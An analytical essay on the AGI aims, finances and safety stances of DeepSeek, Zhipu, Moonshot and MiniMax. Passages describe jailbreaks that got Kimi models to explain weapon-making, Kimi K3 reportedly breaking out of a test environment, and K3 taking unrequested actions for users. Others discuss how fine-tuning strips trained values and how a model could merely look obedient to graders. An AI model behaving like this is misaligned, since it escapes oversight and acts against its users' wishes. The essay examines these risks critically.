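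Acceleration is also a problem for his argument about profit. If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months may become more valuable. Rivals could then charge less and still lose, because their models would be much weaker. Liang names time as one of the two things that separate model companies, but he does not consider that it might matter far more than cost.

On life after AGI, Liang says ordinary people want food, clothes, housing, travel and fun, and don't need a computer for its own sake. He says robots would do the housework and look after the old, many companies would share the income, and China would probably produce the most AI at the lowest price. Liang says more about this than most founders do, but his account leaves out who would control the systems and what people would live on once a model could replace them at work.

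### Outside money and the turn to revenue

DeepSeek's finances have changed far more than its aims. Sinocism (2026), translating a Chinese business article, says the company's first outside funding broke Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". He had not always held that principle. In 2023 he told Yu that he was talking to possible funders and that venture capitalists were a poor match, because they wanted a product quickly and a way to sell their shares. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek instead. By July 2024 he had no plans to raise money and said the ban on advanced chips was the problem.

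The first round raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Liang put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and the state AI fund 1 billion. A second round followed in October, after the suspension over the leak. It raised about 100 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed sources. The target had been 50 billion when talks began.

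In the transcript, Liang gives two reasons for taking the money. The first is to buy chips. He says he would be delighted to spend the whole first round on them within six months, but doubts he can find enough to buy. The second is to keep his staff. He calls keeping the team together DeepSeek's only core interest, the one thing he cannot compromise on, and says the funding has made this easier because employees now hold valuable share options. His researchers have other reasons to stay, but he evidently did not want to rely on those alone.

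His attitude to revenue has changed almost as much. In 2023 he said there was probably no commercial reason for the research. In 2026 he still calls sales a by-product of work on AGI, but he can now explain how they might sustain the company. He told the investors that annual AI revenue of a billion dollars would roughly cover all of DeepSeek's costs, and that if progress stopped altogether, the company could support itself by selling access to its existing models. In September he told investors that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. By then costs were rising too. The company was building data centres, had hired a chief financial officer and was aiming to list in Shanghai in early 2027.

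New shareholders could put pressure on DeepSeek's low prices. In NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding* (2026), analysts Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu question how DeepSeek will balance demands for profit against keeping AI cheap. DeepSeek has already had to choose between free and paying users. On 16 November, because of a shortage of chips and data centres, it limited how much free users could do each day and gave the computing power to paying customers, OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reported. People who could not pay had to wait, although Liang had said in 2024 that AI should be affordable for everyone.

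For now, Liang can overrule his investors. His stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4% after the second round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), but that is still more than two-thirds of the company. What he tells investors about DeepSeek's purpose has stayed close to what he told Waves. According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026), he promised at least one group of them that he would keep developing open models on the way to AGI, and that advancing the technology mattered more to him than making money from it. He would have had little reason to tell them this if he only wanted their money.

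### What DeepSeek's people have said about harm

Chen Deli, a senior researcher, gave the bluntest public warning from anyone at DeepSeek before its policy of December 2026. He spoke on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the Chinese government organises. TechCentral's *DeepSeek warns of social upheaval from AI* (2025), a Reuters story, says that he shared the stage with the chief executives of five other Chinese technology companies. In what was DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year, Chen said he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Gizmodo quotes him as saying he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about what it could do to society.

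Chen worried about AI's effect on jobs. He said AI would be a great help in the near term, but could start replacing some of what people do within five to ten years and take over most human work within ten to twenty. At that point, he said, "tech companies must take on the role of defenders", as translated in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. According to DigiTimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*, this would include telling the public which professions were likely to disappear.

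Chen may have gone further and spoken of the need to recognise the dangers of a race to superintelligence. MGR Online, a Thai news site summarising a South China Morning Post report, attributes this remark to him. It also says that he was there on Liang's behalf and described people and machines as still being in a "honeymoon" phase. His words were translated from Chinese into English and then into Thai, so the exact wording is unreliable. The same account says that DeepSeek restated its commitment to AGI. Chen was asking companies to warn people about the consequences, and nothing in these reports suggests that he wanted them to slow down.

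Six months later Liang made much the same forecast to his investors, but without the worry. His test of whether a model can learn continually is whether it can replace an employee. In the transcript he describes this only as something AI will be able to do, and nobody at the meeting asked what would happen to the employee.

ChinaTalk observed that nobody raised the dangers of AGI, and nobody does anywhere in the fullest Chinese text, including Liang's opening talk. The word *anquan* does not appear in Gelonghui's version, and when Liang uses the ordinary word for risk, *fengxian* (风险), he means risk to the business. The closest he comes to discussing a model behaving badly is hallucination, where a model states false things as fact. He calls this a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but does not treat as a priority.

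This can be read charitably. The meeting was about money, and the investors asked about chips, products and timing. If Liang did send Chen to Wuzhen, he can hardly have objected to a DeepSeek employee talking about harm in public. He may also believe that gradual progress will leave time to notice and correct problems. He does worry that AI will be concentrated in a few hands, and cheap, open models are at least a partial remedy for that. On this reading, the policy of December 2026 put in writing concerns he already had.

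The critical reading starts from the opening talk, where Liang chose the subjects himself. He describes AI that develops its own successor and says the rest of the work will then be easy. Many safety researchers consider such AI the most likely way for people to lose control. Liang shows restraint about profit, users, product lines and working hours, but never applies it to how capable a model should be allowed to become, and he says DeepSeek will push model size as far as its chips allow.

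The audience does not fully explain the omission either. Liang gave both Waves interviews to a journalist, and neither mentions the dangers of AGI. The journalist did not ask about them, but he could have raised them when they discussed how AGI might arrive and what would follow. ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement spoke of unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and did not mention safety or the stakes for humanity. The same omission recurred before different audiences over three years, so the critical reading is the better account of Liang's argument, in which the danger of AGI has no part. It is a weaker account of what he privately believes, because nobody on record had asked him about the danger in that time.

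## Zhipu: Tang Jie's case for AGI with safety built in

Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, wants AGI as much as Liang Wenfeng does, but his argument for it also addresses its dangers. In a letter to staff dated 11 July 2026, Tang described four research programmes for the next two years. The fourth is safety, which he says he most wants to stress.

Tang's words are also better documented than Liang's. The Chinese technology site 36Kr published his whole letter, Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) has the same text, and Bloomberg reviewed a copy. Chinese media call the letter internal, but Tang addressed it to "partners who care about the future of AI" as well as to staff, so he evidently expected outsiders to read it.

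### From a Tsinghua laboratory to Hong Kong

Zhipu grew out of Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he is a professor of computer science. In 2006 the laboratory was running an academic search engine on one desktop computer, and the search engine attracted about ten million users over ten years. Late in 2018 Tang's group designed a system that would think both fast and slowly, as people do according to one psychological theory, and the group founded Zhipu the following year. The company, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, says in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that its "sole objective" since its founding has been "enabling machines to think like humans".

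Tang gave a fuller history on 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu's shares began trading, in a letter printed in 21st Century Business Herald's *智谱上市首日，唐杰发内部信* (2026). He says that in 2021 and 2022 most people thought the aim was as mad as a moon landing. Zhipu went ahead with GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters. One small team trained it and another built the service for selling access, and Tang says the two may not have known about each other.

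Tang's two letters differ on how far GLM-130B preceded ChatGPT. The July letter puts the gap at a year and a half. According to the January letter, Zhipu finished training the model in mid-2022, about five months before ChatGPT came out. The longer figure may count from the start of the project, but it makes Zhipu look like more of a pioneer than the dates support.

Tang is more candid about 2023 and 2024, when he says short-term income and excitement sometimes led the company astray. He credits DeepSeek with waking it up. Liang had talked to him in 2023, but Tang didn't grasp then how committed Liang was to AGI. In 2025 Zhipu concentrated on models that write software. Its revenue more than doubled that year to 724 million yuan, but it lost 4.7 billion yuan.

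The listing valued Zhipu at $6.7 billion, or HK$116.20 a share, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Six months later the shares stood at nearly sixteen times that price, judging from the terms in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*. Zhipu placed the new shares on 9 July, two days before Tang's letter, and said it would spend all the money by the end of 2027. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) therefore treats the letter as explaining where the money would go. That seems right, and it means Tang was writing for shareholders as well as his researchers.

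### What Tang means by AGI

In January Tang wrote that nobody, including Zhipu, could define AGI precisely. By July he had a definition, which he called plain but demanding. He says AGI is the sum of all humanity's wisdom, rather than the wisdom of one genius, and that the only test of reaching it is whether the system can create original knowledge on the level of relativity.

Tang's definition of AGI is far more demanding than the usual one, since a system with the combined ability of all humanity would be superintelligent by almost any definition. His test is easier to meet than his definition, because relativity was largely Einstein's work, and a system could match him while falling far short of humanity's combined ability.

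字母榜 found a similar test in *From AGI to ASI*, a report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026. The test is whether an AI that knew everything available in Einstein's time could derive general relativity by itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that today's systems obviously cannot.

In the same report, Tang argues that superintelligence could arrive even if no single model ever became smarter than a person. If the number of AGI systems running worldwide grew tenfold each year, he writes, there would be 100 million after five years (which implies a start of 1,000). They would think a hundred times more efficiently than before and copy one another's experience freely, so as a group they would be superintelligent. Here AGI means one system about as able as a person, but under Tang's own definition of AGI, the whole group might only just qualify. He could mean either one when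 he says that AGI is the next step, and the two may be many years apart.

### The Touch High plan

Tang calls his plan Touch High (*mogao*, 摸高), after the exercise of jumping to touch the highest mark you can reach. In the first programme, on long tasks, Zhipu wants to build a model that can plan and work for weeks, months or even years, with a new kind of memory that lets it learn as it goes. Given a goal such as designing a cancer drug, it would break the work into thousands of smaller jobs. Tang's other example is a model that searches software for weaknesses continuously, using the methods of a top security expert. He presents this as exciting, but does not mention here that it is also among the most dangerous skills a model can have, because an attacker could use the same weaknesses.

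The second programme would create societies of thousands of AI agents with different skills and "personalities", which would debate, check one another's code and share out computing power. Tang used to talk about companies with one human employee, but he now expects fully automated ones. In January he predicted that 2026 might be the year AI began replacing whole types of job. Neither letter explains how the people who lost those jobs would live.

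The third is full self-training, in which models produce their own training data, compete against one another to generate new knowledge, and rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment. This is a plan for recursive self-improvement, which Tang believes has already begun, since models write code, prepare data and help train other models. He suspects that American companies want clusters of one or two million chips for this purpose.

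Tang is less worried than Liang about continual learning. He thinks releasing new models more often already comes close to it. Frequent releases may keep a model's general knowledge current, but they would not help with Liang's example of a new employee, because a general release would contain nothing about how a particular office works.

Tang says that for two years Zhipu will aim for AGI without pursuing the short-term monetisation of applications (*yingyong bianxian*, 应用变现). This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Zhipu can still sell access to its models. According to its annual results, it had raised the price of that access by 83% since the end of 2025. It also already depended on investors, having spent 3.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue. Tang himself says that the real business opportunities lie in jumps in capability,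 so he is asking investors to wait for a larger return.

The letter ends with a warning that "anything short of the summit is failure", as The Standard translates it. Taken literally, this rules out stopping early. Tang also writes that work on superintelligence must advance together with research on superalignment, which means keeping such a system faithful to what people want. That would require Zhipu to wait whenever alignment research fell behind, but he doesn't say how anyone would know it had, or promise to wait. Elsewhere in the letter, he says that speed matters most.

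The conflict is sharpest in self-training. Tang wants AI to improve faster than the "physical limits" of human engineers allow. Those engineers are slow partly because they inspect what they build, and a company that removes the delay may remove the inspection too. Tang seems to have recognized a problem of this kind by November. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that month and said it created new risks for human oversight.

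A remark from September seems to conflict with this. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* quotes Tang as saying that until models reach true AGI, the safety being discussed may still be a low-level problem. The quotation is second-hand and in Korean translation, so the wording is uncertain. He may have meant only that harder problems lie ahead, which would fit the other two statements. The columnist read the remark as a case for achieving a breakthrough first, and contrasted Tang with the American executives who were then calling for a slower pace.

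### Values inside the model

Tang says that Zhipu insists on writing human ethics, social norms and national laws into the model's value function as underlying axioms, and rejects safety patches added from outside (*waigua shi anquan buding*, 外挂式安全补丁). An outside patch is typically a separate program that checks each request or answer and blocks the bad ones. This works while the developer runs the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the checker out. Building safeguards into the model also makes sense for Zhipu because 74% of its 2025 revenue came from models installed on customers' own computers or private clouds, where the customer may control the checker.

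The technical claim is harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from its current situation onward. It is written V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where s is the situation, each r is the reward at one step, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system learns this estimate from experience. Engineers do not normally write rules into it, and a language model may not use a value function after training.

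Tang probably means the reward, or more loosely the model's whole set of priorities. One known way to train a model on written principles is to have a second model grade answers against them, then favour the answers with better grades. But the model can still trade a principle against other rewards. Suppose it earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 8 for breaking a rule. It will learn to break the rule whenever it cannot finish otherwise. Raising the penalty to 100 prevents this, but the model will then refuse any task where it estimates more than a one-in-ten chance of breaking the rule. An axiom would allow no such trade, so the word is too strong for what this sort of training can do.

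The proposal would work only if the graders could recognise violations, including ones that emerge only after weeks of work by thousands of agents. The model would also have to adopt the rules themselves, even though it could earn the same grades by learning what the graders notice. Tests of its behaviour cannot fully tell the two apart, since a model that had only learned to look obedient would also pass.

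Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internal activity how it reaches its answers. Researchers record which parts of the network become active, form a hypothesis about what a pattern represents, then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted. Doing this reliably for a whole model would be a large advance, and would let them check whether a rule about deception, for example, actually governs what the model does. Explaining a few behaviours of a model as large as GLM-5.2 would not rule out a dangerous behaviour that nobody had looked for.

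Tang promises *baiyi ji ziyuan* (百亿级资源), or resources on the order of ten billion, for this research, but he doesn't name a currency. National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, repeats the figure without one, while a July column in OhmyNews takes it to be yuan. Yuan is the natural reading for a Chinese company and would make the sum about $1.5 billion. Ten billion US dollars would be more than Zhipu raised in its two large share sales of 2026 combined. Even in yuan, the pledge is three times what the company spent on research and development in 2025. "Resources" could also include computing power and staff that Zhipu would have paid for anyway, so the amount of new money may be much smaller.

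### Could anyone take the values out?

The OhmyNews columnist argues that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can strip away a filter but cannot reach axioms deep in the model. The columnist offers no test of this, and Tang's letter does not make the claim. It is doubtful because training spreads what a model learns across its weights, and whoever has the weights can change any of them. A user can train the model on examples of it agreeing to harmful requests, and each step will push it towards agreeing, however early in its training it learned to refuse. Zhipu might make this slower or more expensive. It could also try to make the model lose useful abilities when somebody tampers with its values, though the letter does not propose this.

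Interpretability could even help the person doing the tampering. A researcher who finds the pattern behind a refusal has also found what to suppress.

Zhipu's self-training programme might change the values without any outside involvement. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, says that each AI in a line of self-improving systems may have to refine the definition of "better" before it builds the next, so later generations could differ greatly from the first. Zhipu could in principle keep the definition fixed and test every new version against it, but the testers would need to understand systems more capable than themselves or trust other AI systems to do the testing.

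So building values into a model protects against ordinary users and accidents, but much less against a determined person who has the weights. Outside tests of GLM models are a better guide to how much protection Zhipu has achieved than Tang's letter is.

### When human welfare and national law conflict

Tang lists human ethics, social norms and national laws without ranking them. They usually agree, for example about murder or fraud. When they conflict, a model that holds all three as axioms has no consistent answer, and somebody has to decide which takes priority.

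Tang doesn't say which country's law he means, but since Zhipu is based in Beijing, it is presumably China's. Zhipu's models are also used well outside China. According to Tang, by January 150,000 developers in 184 countries were using its coding service, and Malaysia had built a national AI platform on its open models. If a historian in Kuala Lumpur asked for an account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which Chinese censorship keeps out of public discussion, an honest answer would serve her and break no law where she lives. But if Chinese law is an axiom, the model should refuse or mislead her.

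The conflict is more serious when a government orders something legal but harmful, such as tracking down peaceful critics. A model that puts human welfare first should refuse, while one that puts the law first should help, and might do so for any official who asked. Laws also change, and although a company can update a filter on its own servers in a day, copies of a model that people have already downloaded would keep following the old law until somebody retrained them.

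An OhmyNews columnist makes the political objection directly, arguing that the laws in Zhipu's model would serve the regime against its citizens and that South Korea should train models on constitutional values such as basic rights and due process. The column overstates its case by quoting Tang as promising that AI will be "loyal" to national law. The Chinese text calls for AI to serve human welfare and national strategy, treats the law separately, and does not mention loyalty.

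The column also argues that American companies face pressure from their own government. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of "ideological bias". Later the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction. The Chinese and American governments both want influence over what models will do, but an American company can publicly challenge its government. Under Tang's proposal, a developer would accept the state's rules before training begins.

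### Openness and national strategy

Tang then seems to diverge from the state's position. He writes that real *anquan* comes from building, sharing and supervising in the open, not from closed technology and barriers. Bloomberg's report in Business Standard translates the word as "security", but "safety" would fit at least as well, since Tang has just discussed how to control superintelligence.

Tang cites foreign companies' decisions to hold back their strongest models as proof that the danger is real, but he draws the opposite conclusion and announces that Zhipu is giving away its own best model, GLM-5.2, under the permissive MIT licence. Open weights let outsiders look for faults that the developer missed or would prefer to hide, but if they find that a model is dangerous, nobody can withdraw it. Tang does not address this problem in the letter, although Zhipu has also written a framework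 for open-weight models with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing.

Tang's other argument for openness is that a few people should not own frontier intelligence or set rules that let them withdraw it at any time. Foreign users had just seen this happen when Anthropic briefly restricted some of its best models after the US government asked it to suspend their use by foreign nationals.

Yet Tang also says that Zhipu set a rule at its founding that AI must serve human welfare and national strategy. Bloomberg's report mentions only national strategy, which makes him sound more like an arm of the state than the Chinese original does. In the January letter, the founding vision is instead to make machines think like people, and helping users, the country and global technology "became" long-term goals through experience. Tang may have moved the national purpose back to the founding because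 it suited a company that had grown up with state backing and was preparing a second listing, in Shanghai.

For now, openness and national strategy fit well. When developers abroad build on GLM, China gains influence and the United States loses some of its power to cut those developers off. In its annual results, Zhipu describes a move from "Made in China" to "Intelligence in China" and calls its work on other countries' national systems "sovereign AI". But this fit depends on what Beijing wants. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) notes that the letter came out just as officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

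If the government imposed such limits, Tang would have to choose between his belief in openness and what he calls a founding rule, and the company would have to obey in any case. His case for openness appears sincere, and Zhipu's releases support it, but he cannot promise openness to people outside China. The letter closes with the same two loyalties, saying that the summit must be high enough to "guard national security" and that the height Zhipu reaches will belong to all humanity.

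### What Zhipu tells its shareholders

Zhipu's business documents share Tang's ambition but say much less about danger. The annual results for 2025 call the company a laboratory driven by "faith in AGI" and reduce its business to a formula:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes, and customers pay for them by volume. Zhipu therefore expects to earn more as its models become more capable and people use them more. The formula does not include safety, and the business review and outlook around it discuss a shortage of computing power but do not mention any risk from AGI. A filing is weak evidence of what directors believe, but Zhipu published these results just months before Tang told staff that society would allow the technology only if it was safe.

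Fundraising since then has followed the same pattern. In September 2026 Zhipu raised another $5 billion and said that about 60% of the net proceeds would support its next models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. OhmyNews adds computing infrastructure to the list. Neither account names interpretability or safety as a purpose, though some of the money could still go to them. Zhipu signed international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so its interest in safety predates Tang's letter. The ten-billion pledge is much more specific, and as a listed company Zhipu could support it by reporting its interpretability spending separately in its accounts.

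## Moonshot AI and MiniMax

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, studied under Tang Jie as an undergraduate at Tsinghua. He then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google's and Meta's AI labs, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, previously spent about six years at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, where he became a vice president, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026). Both founders want AGI, and their companies give models away. More is on record about Moonshot, partly because outsiders questioned so much about its Kimi K3 model.

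### Yang Zhilin's reasons and route

Yang talks about AGI as exploration, much as Liang does. Moonshot's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon". Quoted in AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, he says that people usually see only the lit side, while the dark side is mysterious and full of potential. "For us, it's about exploring the unknown," he says. He also has a more practical aim. Quoted in the Tech Buzz China profile, he says that AI is about how to change the world over ten to twenty years, not which product he can find a market for in the next one or two.

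But Yang never shared Liang's early indifference to business. On 21 February 2024 the Chinese social media account Overseas Unicorn published a long interview with him, which ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* presents in English. In it he describes Moonshot as combining "OpenAI's technology idealism" with "ByteDance's business philosophy". ByteDance built TikTok by learning what each user wants to watch, and personalised AI is one of the interview's themes.

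Personalisation was also part of Yang's technical plan. His early focus was context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In October 2023, the first Kimi assistant could take in 200,000 characters. Yang argued that in the long run nobody should need to retrain a model for a particular user, because the model could read its whole history with that user and adapt as it went.

Longer context is a possible answer to Liang's example of the new employee. A model that had read every message in the office would know who Xiao Wang is without any new training. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens, compared with about 200,000 characters for the first Kimi, but that may still be too few. If twenty people in an office each write 5,000 words a day, they produce four million words in about two months of working days, several times what K3 can hold. The model would also have to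 work out from those messages how to do the job, which is harder than looking up a name. Longer context reduces the need for continual learning but may not remove it.

By 2026 Yang had turned his attention to agents. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter summary of a 90-minute interview, presents him as saying that reasoning and acting are separate abilities that labs build in different ways. On this view, Anthropic's Claude can be one of the best agents without being the best reasoner. He also holds that AGI has no finish line. Tang, by contrast, has named a test, which is original knowledge on the level of relativity. Such a test gives a company a point at which it might pause and reassess. Without a finish line, Moonshot would have to choose that point for some other reason, such as a dangerous ability found in testing.

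Moonshot already uses its models to build their successors. The company wrote in *Kimi K3* (2026), its launch post of 16 July, that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, and faster ones let a lab train more with the same hardware. K3 also worked for 48 hours without human help to design a chip that runs a very small model built on K3's own architecture, though the chip exists only in simulation. This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement, since people still chose the goals, and Moonshot presents it purely as an achievement.

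Whether Yang sees a danger in it is unclear. ChinaTalk lists the main themes of the 2024 interview as competition with OpenAI, the pursuit of AGI, data, personalisation and Yang's leadership, and doesn't mention safety. This is weak evidence of what he thinks now, because a list of themes can leave out individual remarks and Moonshot was only about a year old at the time.

### What Moonshot's openness is for

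Moonshot gives two reasons for publishing its weights. In its *Kimi K3* model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, it says it wants to make frontier intelligence available for "research, deployment, and further innovation". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. According to Colville, the company added a defensive reason with that model, hoping that open release would spread the means of cyber defence "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems". This reason is close to Liang's and Tang's dislike of a few companies controlling the technology.

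The licence shows a third interest, revenue. Willison (2026) recalled in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, its only addition to the permissive MIT licence was that very large commercial users had to display the model's name. For K3, Moonshot kept that rule and added a stricter one. A company that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its total revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt.

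This protects Moonshot from the problem Liang described to his investors, in which another company runs a developer's open model and charges less for it. Big cloud companies now need Moonshot's permission to do that. Small ones don't, but few of them could compete, because the weights take up 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more AI chips. Fortune (2026) gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Cost explains only part of the difference between K3 and GLM-5.2, since K3 uses 2.6 times as many parameters for each token (104 billion compared with 40 billion) but its price is 3.4 times as high.

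The licence covers misuse much more briefly. It requires users to comply with "applicable laws and regulations" and does not list forbidden uses. Such a list would not stop a criminal, but it would show which uses Moonshot worries about.

### Kimi K3 and the September review

When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, it promised to publish the weights by 27 July and a technical report with details of the architecture, training and evaluations. It published both on the 27th. It also released three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The launch post contained no promise to test K3 for dangerous abilities before release, and neither the post nor the model card includes results from such tests. Moonshot may still have run some. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on the release, includes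 a cyber-capability evaluation in its summary of results. British and American government testers were also working on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in the eleven days before the weights came out.

Moonshot does mention safety in one footnote to the model card, to explain rivals' scores. Its own coding benchmark has 80 tasks, some about cybersecurity and safety. Moonshot reports that the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked ten tasks, while Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back to another model on thirteen. It gives no count for K3. If every task carries the same weight, the ten blocked tasks could have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by up to 12.5 points, and it finished only 8.1 behind K3. Moonshot was right to disclose this, because otherwise readers would take the whole gap for a difference in skill. The footnote also shows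 how a model can score higher on a benchmark because it has fewer safeguards.

The most interesting safety statement is in the launch post's list of limitations, under the heading "Excessive proactiveness". Moonshot warns that when K3 encounters a small problem or an unclear request, "it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. The user may have asked for something harmless and the model does something else, so the risk extends beyond bad content and malicious users. It resembles a mild form of loss of control, though Moonshot does not use that term and lists the problem between a compatibility issue and a gap in user experience.

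Moonshot's remedy is for users to write stricter instructions, which is weak protection because a model that misjudges what its user wants may also misjudge the instructions. According to Mint's summary, DeepSeek advises restricting agents' permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for significant operations. An agent without permission to delete a file cannot delete it, even if it misreads the prompt. This became a more practical concern in August, when K3 left Frontier Security's test environment. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, according to the Reuters story published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

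Moonshot did respond in September to a more familiar problem, the jailbreaking of its models. In July, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had found that it could use elaborate instructions to get two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to ignore their safeguards. The models then explained how to make a biological weapon and carry out a contract killing. The BBC broke the story, and LB.ua's *Китайські моделі ШІ Kimi розповіли дослідникам як створити біологічну зброю* (2026) relayed it in Ukrainian on 30 September. A model's description of a weapon may be useless in practice, and LB.ua notes that jailbreaks take time and persistence. Still, a safeguard that a patient person can get around offers little protection against people determined to do harm.

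Moonshot said it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard, and that it welcomed outside feedback as an important part of making AI better and safer. In the statements LB.ua reports, Moonshot did not promise to publish the review, finish it by a certain date or change how it releases weights. LB.ua does not report when Mindgard told Moonshot about the findings. Moonshot could have delayed the release of K3's weights if it had known before 27 July. By late September, it could improve its own service and future models, but not the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

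### Yan Junjie and "Intelligence with Everyone"

MiniMax started in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, to build AGI that could handle several media. According to Turing Post, people in Chinese AI circles found the idea hard to believe, but the founders were convinced that intelligence was an engineering problem. MiniMax later made the video generator Hailuo and Talkie, an app for talking to AI characters. Liang leaves video generation out of his plans and would presumably consider both products distractions.

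Yan answers the question of whom AGI is for with the company's slogan. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which MiniMax (2025) published in full, he called "Everyone's AI" a core belief that had guided him for fifteen years. TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) reports that he also said AGI was bound to be achieved. If it is, a company can choose only how widely to share it, which is what Yan stresses.

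MiniMax's *3 billion interactions*, a post about an event for its partners, made the bolder claim that "Intelligence with Everyone" is the most efficient and "the only way to realize AGI". The post treats wide access as a means of reaching AGI, whereas most people think of it as something that follows. This is partly reasonable, because users supply money and show a developer where its models fail. But "only" is much harder to defend, because DeepSeek got close to the frontier while paying little attention to user numbers. Nobody has reached AGI by either route, so the claim remains open. At least one of the post's usage figures is probably wrong, because three billion interactions and 300 trillion tokens a day would come to 100,000 tokens per interaction, about the length of a novel.

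In the 2025 speech, Yan said that different models would have different strengths, that the industry was moving towards systems in which several models and tools work together, and that open models were approaching the best closed ones. Tang also expects societies of agents, but he plans to build them at Zhipu, while Yan was describing the whole industry. Having many models makes it harder for one company to dominate. It does less to prevent loss of control, because a large group of agents from different developers could be harder to stop than a single system, with nobody responsible for the whole group.

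The best evidence that Yan means what he says about openness is a pledge that would cost him money. Around July 2026, MiniMax announced on Hugging Face that it had raised $2 billion and that Yan, its chief executive, would give 1% of the company's equity from his own holdings to support the open-source AI community over four years. The stated goal was "accessible AGI". The pledge is partly an investment, since it should also attract developers to MiniMax's models, and its value as evidence depends on whether he hands over the shares.

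In his statements about access and the inevitability of AGI, Yan mentions no dangers beyond content and misuse. MiniMax has at least formally accepted that other dangers exist by signing the Seoul safety commitments, but Yan's own view of them is unclear.

### Beside DeepSeek and Zhipu

All four companies need outside money, but DeepSeek's founder can most easily ignore his investors because he still owns two-thirds of the company. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to Fortune. It sells access to models that it also gives away, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American. The K3 licence suggests that Moonshot takes this income more seriously than DeepSeek does. MiniMax answers to shareholders, as Zhipu does, but has different customers. It had served 212 million users by January 2026, many of them outside China,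 while most of Zhipu's revenue comes from models installed on customers' own systems. Moonshot is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it or MiniMax depends more on sales.

Zhipu has the closest declared ties to the state. It had early state-backed investors, and its founder lists national strategy among the company's purposes. The evidence about the other three is harder to interpret. On 19 January 2026, Yan spoke at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the next five-year plan. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* notes that Liang was the only founder of a large-model company to have attended such a symposium before Yan. Such an invitation shows that officials consider a company important, but not that they direct it.

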